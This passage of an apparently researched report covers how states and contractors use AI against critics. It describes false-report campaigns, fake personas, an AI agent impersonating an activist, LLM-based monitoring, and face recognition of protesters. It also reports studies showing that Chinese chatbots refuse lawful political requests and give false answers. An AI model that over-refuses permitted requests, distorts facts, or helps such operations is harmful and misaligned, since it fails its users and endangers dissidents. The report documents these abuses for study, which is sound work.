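The second step makes the method effective. A complaint about an invented post is easy to dismiss, but Hui wrote the reported words, and a reviewer who sees only his reply does not see what provoked it. The user claimed that X had restricted Hui's account as a result. OpenAI checked on 29 November 2025 and found that X had placed a restriction notice over the account, which had 11,055 followers. Only X can see who complained and how its systems responded, so only X could say whether the false reports caused the restriction.

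The user said that operators backed some of these false reports with AI-generated "screenshots" of the supposed offence. The user also claimed that, in a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X, more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments, filed false reports and sent the owner terrorist images by direct message. Direct messages and reports leave no public trace, so those claims rest on the user's word.

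Teacher Li's case shows how hard it is to find out why a critic's account has become difficult to find. Li, whose real name is Li Ying, lives in Italy and became widely known in late 2022 for publishing news and footage of the protests against China's Covid controls that people inside the country could not safely post. Around an anniversary of those protests, his account shared a screenshot indicating that X had stopped suggesting it in searches. *China*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, reports that searching X for his username and his Chinese account name did not turn up the real account. The group called on X to end the "shadow ban" and explain how it resists censorship requests from authoritarian governments. The searches confirm that people could not easily find him, but not whether the cause was false reports, a government request or an error in X's software.

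Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, calls this approach "the weaponization of platform governance" in OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*. The phrase fits because the harassers can succeed by getting a platform to apply its ordinary rules to the wrong person, without persuading any readers.

### Forged papers and false officials

An operator whose false complaints fail can try a forged court document. According to the user, a Chinese security official said that operators had forged papers from a US county court and sent them to a social media company, hoping it would remove a dissident's account. The official admitted that the attempt had not been carried through but thought it showed potential. The user named neither the company nor the court, so outsiders cannot look for the papers. OpenAI did not report that AI had produced them. Still, a language model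 can easily imitate the wording of a court order, and a company's legal department would have to check with the court to be sure an order was genuine.

The user also wrote that operators had once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Such a warning would frighten anyone whose visa or asylum claim was undecided. The claim is among the hardest to verify because the user did not name the dissident and the warning may have reached nobody else.

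Inside China, the teams could use police powers. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, and explained how officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. In another case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures as if local people had made the posters. Because the photographs were genuine, a test for AI-generated images would not have exposed them. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters the whole system was "industrialized", meaning that it went well beyond trolling.

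OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all of these claims, but some retellings omit that caveat. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written in defence of Teacher Li and other exiles, presents the 300 operators and the use of DeepSeek and Qwen as findings, although both claims come from the user's own reports.

### Whether the harassment works

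Very little of this material drew much engagement. In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3 per cent, received over 300 shares or comments, and some of the shares may have come from the operation's own accounts.

These figures deserve more trust than the user's success stories, since an official gains little by telling superiors that almost every post failed. They also fit OpenAI's own observations that none of the YouTube videos in the campaign against Takaichi had more than four views and that its most-viewed Pixiv picture had 108. Part of the campaign had already disappeared, because by the user's own count the platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

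Better writing would probably not have helped much. In the same report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them posted by different X accounts. An account with over 600,000 followers drew more than 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers drew 57. Six posts are a small sample, but since they all came from the same prompt, the difference in views lay mostly in who posted them, and a language model does not give an account an audience by writing its posts.

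Reach is as poor a measure of harm here as it was for the deepfakes, because the intended audience is often the target. A threatening reply appears under the critic's own post and may be the first thing they see in the morning, even if nobody else reads it. An abuse report goes to a moderator or a piece of software. A fake obituary does harm if the dissident's mother sees it. Hundreds of insults under every post may also persuade sympathetic readers to stay out of the conversation, which view counts don't measure.

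Baker proposes judging such operations instead by their institutional capacity, meaning their permanent staff, accounts and routines. This is a good measure of how seriously a state takes the work but a poor measure of harm, which is better judged by what happens to the critics. According to the user's reports, dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up, and platforms had taken some accounts down. OpenAI thinks these claims should be taken seriously, given the physical and psychological pressure the user also described. But nobody has published a before-and-after count of followers or posts that would test them.

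OpenAI found that the accounts of Teacher Li, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan user were all still active at the end of November 2025, though X had restricted Hui's. These three accounts are poor evidence of what happened to other targets, because critics who had closed their accounts would be much harder to find. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that targets of digital threats interviewed by Citizen Lab also described withdrawing from advocacy. The interviews give some independent support to the claims that critics were silenced, but they cannot isolate the effect of this campaign.

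Targets may also have reasons to keep quiet about the harassment. A profile of Teacher Li in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* describes daily threats and harassment against him and the people around him, and pressure on him to return. He has never told the full story in public, largely because he does not want to add to the climate of fear. His silence on the subject is a form of resistance, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence of the harm.

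### A contractor for provincial governments

In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of accounts probably run by members of the social media team at a private Chinese technology firm with provincial-level government clients. If OpenAI is right, this case belongs on the middle step of the scale. Most of the group's English-language work blamed American data centres for rising electricity prices, but the operators also addressed Chinese people living abroad.

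The firm's operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Teacher Li and then for short insults to direct at his team's X account, although the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They also tried to harass other political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi. It is unclear how many insults, if any, the firm published by other means. Two sets of operators targeted Teacher Li months apart, which suggests that the state's priorities shaped the choice of target more than any one office did.

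The firm tried encouragement with another critic, a YouTuber who had once been a police officer in China. The operators invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and had ChatGPT write messages from them urging him to talk about the failures of US policy. OpenAI says the tactic appears to be new. A critic who takes the advice may gradually cover China less without ever noticing any hostility.

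ChatGPT did more of the routine work here than in the February case. The operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also used the model to extract usernames, add or remove links and arrange data for spreadsheets. Like the police user, they had it polish their work reports, one of which was a detailed study of Facebook. The study recommended building believable personas through posts about daily life, having accounts interact so that their activity looked natural, buying advertisements, and keeping backup accounts because the firm expected to lose some in the normal course of business.

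In the same report, OpenAI described a second group whose users requested short, colloquial Chinese-language comments in bulk, some of which attacked dissidents. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion on command. Their prompts, which included a request for a monitoring system, used the vocabulary of Chinese public security work. That vocabulary is suggestive, but OpenAI could not establish which institution employed them, so the group stays on the lowest step on the published evidence.

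Despite the automation, OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. The activity had stayed on one platform and attracted little or no engagement.

### Similar networks elsewhere

China's operations are the best documented, but other governments and companies have built comparable ones. In Iran, Anthropic found that a provincial Islamic propaganda office ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. In its content factory, named Catapult, dozens of activists rewrote public bulletins from the security services and published them under personas with no visible connection to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

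This operation and two related Iranian ones used Claude for much of their organisation, including operating manuals and systems of personas. Together they produced databases naming opposition figures and aggressive material against the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. Anthropic assessed that all three worked within or on behalf of named state institutions, partly because their documents carried official branding and public sources confirmed the roles of some of the people involved. Much as in the Chinese case, AI drafted the plans and adapted the text while people ran the operations.

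A campaign that Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates used about 300 fake influencer accounts. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". The campaign was mainly meant to attack the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and to answer criticism of the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, so it was only partly aimed at dissent. The operator also used Claude to compile personal files on prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament.

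In Malaysia the state's role is much less certain. An operator linked to the Istanbul firm BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build a platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software kept each account active for a while before using it, to make the account look real. The operator also fabricated dossiers of allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations, and asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The operator sought a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. Trying to help the government's image does not make the operator a state agent, so this case belongs on the lowest step.

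The operator that Anthropic associates with the surveillance vendor S2T had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used them against real people before the ban. The contractor in the Uyghur case planned to target journalists at the Uyghur Post with mass complaints and bot amplification, and to portray their outlet as a foreign front, but there is no evidence that the campaign took place. The plan closely resembles what the Chinese police user claimed had happened to Hui Bo, which suggests that false reporting is a shared method rather than one office's invention.

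Newer operations may need fewer people. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes groups linked to Iran, China and Israel that used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate activity. These agents are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The Iranian and Chinese groups used open-source systems. The summary covers political influence in general, so it does not establish that agents have taken over the harassment of dissidents. The Russian and Iranian cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) also concern geopolitical messaging, spread through invented journalists and a false think tank.

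Anthropic linked the most elaborate impersonation so far to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, including people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people. No state was behind this, but a security service could use the same method to pose as a dissident and question the dissident's friends. The fake Hui Bo accounts on X and Bluesky, by comparison, had copied little more than his name and photograph.

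## Language models that monitor and censor what people write

A government has to find its critics before it can harass them, and in China that work became an industry long before language models existed. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, dates the industry to 2007, when parents looking for their missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that held more than 400 workers in slave-like conditions, and anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. State media, universities and private firms soon began selling "public opinion monitoring", and by 2013 local governments made up 57 per cent of the clients. The service needed many staff to read the posts, but language models can now do much of that reading.

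### From a post to a police visit

A complete monitoring system collects posts, sorts them by topic and sentiment, ranks the people who wrote them by supposed risk, and writes a summary for an official, who decides what to do. Most documented cases cover only some of these steps, and many come from plans, sales material or requests to a chatbot.

Collecting posts relies more on ordinary programming than on AI. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of users, probably in China, who worked on a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to their sales pitches, it collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and looked for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to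 intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify the claims, and nobody has identified a client, so the case stays on the lowest step of the attribution scale. OpenAI saw some of the code, which most often listed a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, as the model running the tool.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that the "water army" group, whose employer it could not establish, had asked ChatGPT to propose a more targeted system. The system would scrape "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, keep logs, download videos for analysis and send risk notifications. "Key persons" is a Chinese police term for people under special watch, so the system would start from a list of names. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it.

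The best evidence at the sorting stage is a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server in China linked to the search company Baidu. It held hundreds of gigabytes of articles, each with the same instruction telling a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. Military affairs, social developments and current political affairs had the highest priority. The articles included advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. When China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software can read.

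The leak has become known as censorship data, but its articles included official announcements that no censor would delete, so the aim may have been to track topics more than to remove posts. China Media Project examined only a small part of the data and could not confirm that Baidu produced it or determine whether regulators set the categories, so the case has no clear place on the attribution scale.

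Software can score people as well as posts. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study funded by the Human Rights Foundation, describes the moderation system of Tencent, the company behind WeChat. The system assigns users behavioural risk scores and raises the penalties for repeated or severe violations. It can also check nicknames, group chats and announcements inside workplace software. These details come from Tencent's own description of its product. The state's role is clearer, because Chinese law obliges platforms to police their users.

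One proposal would have extended monitoring beyond what people write. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal left undefined. The user did not ask for help building it, and OpenAI does not know whether any agency has such a tool.

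Generative AI adds most at the summary stage, since older software could count posts and draw charts but could not explain them to a superior. Eefung, a monitoring company in Changsha, claims that its report-writing product makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. The "water army" group asked ChatGPT for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. Anthropic described a Chinese religious affairs office that produced thousands of investigations a month, which suggests the scale this work can reach. However, if the model misunderstands a joke, an official who reads only the summary may never find out.

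Platforms usually act first. According to Ryan and colleagues, AI systems delete banned material within seconds. They can also lower a post's rank in search results and feeds, which its author may never notice. Baidu reports that it has worked with police on more than 100 criminal cases. Its tools focus on fraud and cybercrime, but political posts could reach the police in the same way. The least documented step is how a post flagged by AI leads to an arrest for dissent. The police user whom OpenAI banned described a woman's arrest over a pro-Taiwan tweet, but did not say that AI had found the tweet.

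### What a language model adds to a keyword filter

A keyword filter compares text with a list of banned words. It is fast and costs little to run, but people can evade it with a misspelling or a word that sounds the same. It also blocks innocent uses of a banned word because it cannot distinguish a complaint from a joke or a news report.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law, describes messages being blocked on WeChat. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message appeared on the sender's computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. A second user tried the same phrase with the same result. A simple word list could have blocked these messages, and Law's account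 does not establish which technology WeChat used.

A language model processes the whole sentence, so it can recognise sarcastic praise for a minister as criticism even when none of the words are on a blocklist. An operator can change what the model looks for by rewriting a plain-language instruction.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models can make the distinctions censors care about. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave four Chinese models a set of political requests and asked them to judge how far each would help people organise. Three completed the task and correctly labelled criticism that involved no organising 95.2 per cent of the time. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to label most of the requests about organising in China. A chatbot trained to avoid politics can therefore work poorly as a censor, though a company building a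 monitoring tool could presumably remove the restriction. The study also used clearly worded requests, and real dissidents often avoid clear language on purpose.

Law explains why coded speech remains hard for censorship software to interpret. The more a state punishes criticism, the less of it people write openly, so the state's software has fewer examples to learn from. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". Posts from X or Facebook help only partly, because people inside China write differently under censorship. Law therefore advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors have fewer examples of coded language, although plain posts are easier for the same software to interpret.

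Chinese companies still hire people to review content that software handles poorly. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025, in which employers asked for "political acumen" and sensitivity to news. The most common pay was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about US$420 to US$840). At Baidu, software reviews content first, and people handle satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context. Baidu then trains the model on their decisions, which helps automate the reviewers' work. Models have improved since 2025, so companies may need fewer reviewers now.

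Minority languages are a separate difficulty. About 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans live in China, too few to justify a company building an advanced model for them, and DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle their languages poorly. The state has therefore paid for the work itself. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its website describes a planned platform for "public-opinion prevention and control", which would analyse text, pictures and video.

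The laboratory also plans to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, so the same platform could monitor exiles. The laboratory's funding and its own description of its purpose show that the state is responsible for it. It is less clear whether the finished platform exists, since the laboratory describes it as a goal.

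### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a government scans 10 million accounts to find 1,000 protest organisers, using a system that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
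| All accounts | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 100,980 flagged people, just under 1 per cent, are organisers. The rest are false alarms, which outnumber the organisers because 1 per cent of a very large group is much bigger than 99 per cent of a very small one.

Reducing false alarms would change this result far more than catching the last ten organisers. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary users, about 9 per cent of the people on its list would be organisers. For half the people on the list to be organisers, the system could wrongly flag only about one ordinary user in 10,000.

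A police force might still find the original list useful, because about one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to an organiser, compared with one in 10,000 of all accounts. If an officer needs five minutes to check an account, checking all 10 million would take more than 830,000 hours, and checking the flagged ones would take about 8,400. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the list to about 1,980 people, including about 980 organisers, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same joke.

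The people on the list suffer most from these errors. An official who misses the organiser of a large protest may lose his job, but he risks little by summoning a student who only complained about rents. The student has no effective way to appeal, and her friends may conclude that complaining is dangerous, which benefits a government that wants people to keep quiet.

Police in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, use mass surveillance software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, but police had orders to follow it without question, according to Ryan and colleagues. The platform draws on many kinds of data and is not a language model, but an order like that would turn any system's false alarms into interrogations or detentions.

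False alarms do cause repressive states some problems. Officers waste time on them, and people who stop complaining also stop telling the government what is going wrong. Law cites an estimate from a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced this spending.

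### Foreign students and immigrants in the United States

The best-documented case outside China is in the United States. In March 2025 Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was launching "Catch and Revoke". The programme would include AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for evidence of sympathy with terrorism expressed after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

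The government cited national security as its justification. A senior State Department official told Axios that it would be "negligent" to ignore public information that AI tools could review, and that a post that looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. Officials also pointed to the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, which lets the secretary of state revoke the visas of foreigners deemed a threat.

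Senior officials described the programme themselves, so the case belongs on the top step. It is a less clear example of dissent, because foreign students who protest against Israel or the United States are not criticising their own governments. But they live under American authority and can lose the right to stay because of what they write.

JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that officials have been "coy" about AI's role in tracking visa applicants, and that consular officers make the final decisions. *'Catch and Revoke' Program Takes Off*, a note to clients from the law firm Jackson Lewis, reports that about 300 people had lost their visas under the programme by April 2025. That figure does not show how many cases began with an AI flag.

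A model that sorts posts needs a definition of what to look for, and a court has found serious faults in the one U.S. officials used. Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case* describes a September 2025 ruling in which Judge Young held that noncitizens in the United States have the same freedom of speech as citizens. He found that officials treated campus protests about Palestine as "pro-Hamas" by definition. The administration had publicly accused one student, Rumeysa Ozturk, of supporting Hamas, although an internal State Department memo noted no evidence that she had supported terrorism or taken part in antisemitic activity. The findings concern officials' judgement rather than software, but a model that applied their definition accurately would make the same mistake on many more accounts.

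Three labour unions are challenging the surveillance itself. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), they allege that the government uses AI to find noncitizens with views it dislikes, and immigration enforcement to silence them. The government replied that the unions lack standing, the legal right to bring the case, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the suit go forward, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that welcomed the ruling. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

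The monitoring has also spread beyond students. Schwenk (2025) reported in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* that the immigration agency had bought Zignal Labs software, which the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use. In September 2025 the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over noncitizens' speech about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That directive covered much more than support for Hamas, though the project's entry doesn't link it to AI.

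*ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2 December 2026) reported that two ICE units were monitoring public posts. According to a document on the monitoring, users can opt out by not posting, which amounts to advising anyone who wants to criticise the agency in public to censor themselves.

### Censorship built into chatbots

Monitoring acts on what people have already written, but a chatbot can intervene earlier by withholding a fact or declining to help with a petition. Although outsiders can sometimes find and count deleted posts, only the user sees a chatbot's refusal.

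China's rules require some of this. Under measures issued in 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", and services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release. Ryan and colleagues describe a newer national standard under which companies test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. If a company makes its chatbot refuse political questions in order to pass such tests, it is acting under state compulsion, which puts it on the middle step.

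In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

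Besides refusing some questions, models gave incomplete or false answers. One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship omitted the system that blocks foreign websites and included the claim that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. The rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the American range, so wrong answers are a less consistent sign of censorship than refusals.

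Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese training text or weaker technology might explain the gap. The two groups of models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, and the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. Both results point towards deliberate restriction, but Pan and Xu caution that they compared existing models and did not prove that regulation caused the difference.

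Liu and colleagues tested newer models and came closer to isolating the effect of political context on refusals. They wrote lawful, peaceful political requests and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

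The Chinese models refused about 60 per cent of requests that would help people act together, compared with 33 per cent of those that only expressed a view. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The chatbots were less selective than those censors, and refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising. A company has reason to be this cautious, since a forbidden answer could get it into trouble with the regulator, while an unnecessary refusal does it little harm.

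American models showed a weaker version of the pattern, refusing 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Sensitivity about China therefore does not by itself prove state censorship. In a broader comparison of political and other harmful requests, the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant. The evidence is strongest where the same model answered the same request differently.

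Counting only outright refusals, or testing only in English, can also understate how much the models restrict political help. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' answers to political requests were evasive, for example recommending official channels or hedging until the help was useless. In English, the figure was 2 per cent.

A model can absorb a government's views from its training text, even if no one gives it rules about what to refuse. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a web page, reports that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text closely matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), a model called China an autocracy, but after researchers trained it on 64,000 extra examples of state-scripted text, it called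 China democratic. Raters found Claude Sonnet's Chinese answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English ones 68.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic had no Chinese censor to satisfy, so the more likely cause is the text available in each language.

Restrictions on a model's answers can tighten from one version to the next. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes the researcher Alex Colville, who found that DeepSeek's R1 model at first listed China's disputes in the South China Sea in detail. A few months later, the updated version gave less detail and defended the official position more firmly.

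They can also affect questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Chinese models answered questions about human rights or opposition in other countries by reciting Beijing's positions, sometimes without mentioning the country they were asked about. A filter on a company's own servers affects only people who use its service, but a restriction inside an open-weight model goes with every downloaded copy. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of server filters from those of restrictions inside the models, though they also found the difference between Chinese and foreign settings in open-weight models.

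## Face recognition used to identify protesters

Software that monitors what people write does not identify someone who only stands in a crowd. Police who want to punish that person first need a name, and face recognition can supply one from a photograph. It is not generative AI, because it produces a score for how closely two faces resemble each other, not text or pictures.

### How a match works

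The Social Justice Center, a Georgian human rights group, describes face recognition as a two-stage process of turning a face into a digital template and comparing it with stored ones. In practice there are four steps:

1. Software finds the faces in a photograph or a frame of video.
2. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, the template. Its training has adjusted it so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists.
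3. The system compares the new template with those in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It reports every pair that scores above a chosen threshold.

SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, distinguishes between using face recognition to confirm a person's identity and using it to search for a stranger. A phone that checks its owner's face makes one comparison, with a willing subject close to the camera. Police searching for a stranger make many comparisons, often with footage taken from a distance, and get less accurate results.

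No match-score threshold works for every search. Suppose a blurred frame of a protester scores 72 out of 100 against her own identity photograph and 74 against another woman's. If the threshold is 70, the system reports both women. At 73 it reports only the other woman, and at 75 it reports nobody.

Over many searches, a higher threshold produces fewer wrong names but misses more people. The error rates in this table are invented to show the pattern.

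| Threshold | Protesters missed, out of 100 | Wrong names per search, 1,000 faces | Wrong names per search, 1 million faces | Wrong names per search, 1 billion faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 70 | 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 |

Larger databases produce more false matches because every extra face is another chance of one. A score threshold of 70 works well for a watchlist of 1,000 people but badly for a national identity register. Many systems show an officer only the few highest-scoring names, which shortens the list, but the top match can still be wrong. If the protester is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

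The databases in use are already very large. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) describes the US government collection that immigration agents search from their phones. One traveller may appear in many of the images, so the collection may cover fewer than 1.2 billion people.

An officer can catch a false match by looking for other evidence before acting. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests when they treated the software's possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

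### Where language models come in

Language models can help police before and after a face match. Some AI models process pictures and text together, so an officer could type "woman in a red coat with a megaphone" and find the relevant frames in hours of video, even if she had covered her face. Once the police had a name, a language model could merge reports, travel records and social media posts about her and draft the case file. The Malian platform that Anthropic described already does something similar with voices, recognising a speaker and then writing a dossier.

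*ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine showing that data held on a person by ICE, the US immigration agency, can feed into border screening. Palantir, which supplies ICE's case management software, is meanwhile expanding its biometric and analytical tools. Merging records does not require a language model. Using one would be faster, but its summary could hide that a case began with a doubtful face match.

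The evidence in the protest cases that follow points to face matching and human operators, not to generative AI.

### Russia: a cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not include his name, but officers identified him in less than two days. On 30 August they arrested him at an underground station and, by his account, told him that the metro's face recognition cameras had picked him out.

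A solo protest in Russia needs no advance notice unless the protester uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that one protester's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283).

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the leading judgment on the subject, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used face recognition to identify Glukhin. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record its use or tell him about it. The judges asked the Russian government directly and got no answer. They also pointed to the speed of the identification, the lack of any other explanation, and the government's reliance on a decree about metro cameras that detect wanted people. The case is at the top of the attribution scale because a court made the finding, although the court inferred it without an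 answer from the government.

Russia defended the measures under its police law, its code of minor offences and the metro decree. The Court accepted that these gave the police a legal basis, but strongly doubted that the rules were adequate, since they set no limits on whom police could target or for which offences. It did not need to settle that question, because it found that using such an intrusive technique against a peaceful man accused of a minor offence met no "pressing social need" and violated his rights to private life and free expression. The Court awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights, and it had stopped communicating with the Court about the case in March 2022.

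The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not ban face recognition. Cocito (2024) takes it to mean that the blanket identification of protesters violates their rights unless detailed rules and safeguards are in place. That reading may be too generous to the police. The Court objected largely because the offence was trivial and the protest harmless, and better rules would not change either fact.

Glukhin was an early example of a wider practice. The Court quoted OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project, which counted 219 detentions in 2018 made after protests had ended, and found that police began to use such detentions widely in 2020. Police detained people at workplaces and in university classes, and one person in a school lesson. OVD-Info attributes the growth to face recognition and the monitoring of social media. It also acknowledges that police files rarely mention the technology,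 so the number of these detentions that began with a face match is unknown.

### Georgia: fines by camera

Georgia has used the method on a much larger scale. Mass protests began in late November 2024, after the government suspended talks on joining the European Union. Police used water cannon and rubber bullets, but the crowds kept returning. In December the authorities banned face coverings at protests and raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari (about $1,800). The higher fine is more than two months' average pay, based on the salary figure in The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines*.

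Police fined people they had no obvious way of knowing. A 26-year-old who uses the pseudonym Luka told OC Media's *Georgian Dream is watching* that he was not a public figure or politically active online. Police fined him over an evening in February 2025, which he thought was the only one when he had not covered his face.

Georgia's interior ministry has never explained how it identifies people. In their reports, its officers write only that they upload footage to a "special electronic system". The lawyer Nika Simonishvili told AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* that a prosecutor once said in a hearing, "We use Artificial Intelligence", before a colleague told the prosecutor to be quiet. The ministry itself issues the fines, so its responsibility is clear and the case belongs on the top step. Its use of face recognition is a strong inference. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia repressive laws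 effectively criminalize peaceful protests* (2025) calls it "reported" and notes that convictions frequently rely on surveillance footage.

Purchase records support the inference. The ministry has bought a Russian face recognition system, Polyface, through six contracts since 2013. AlgorithmWatch compared the tender papers and the product's documentation with footage from the cameras and identified three ways in which the police may use it:

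- The software scans a live feed by itself, holding each face on screen long enough to capture a usable image.
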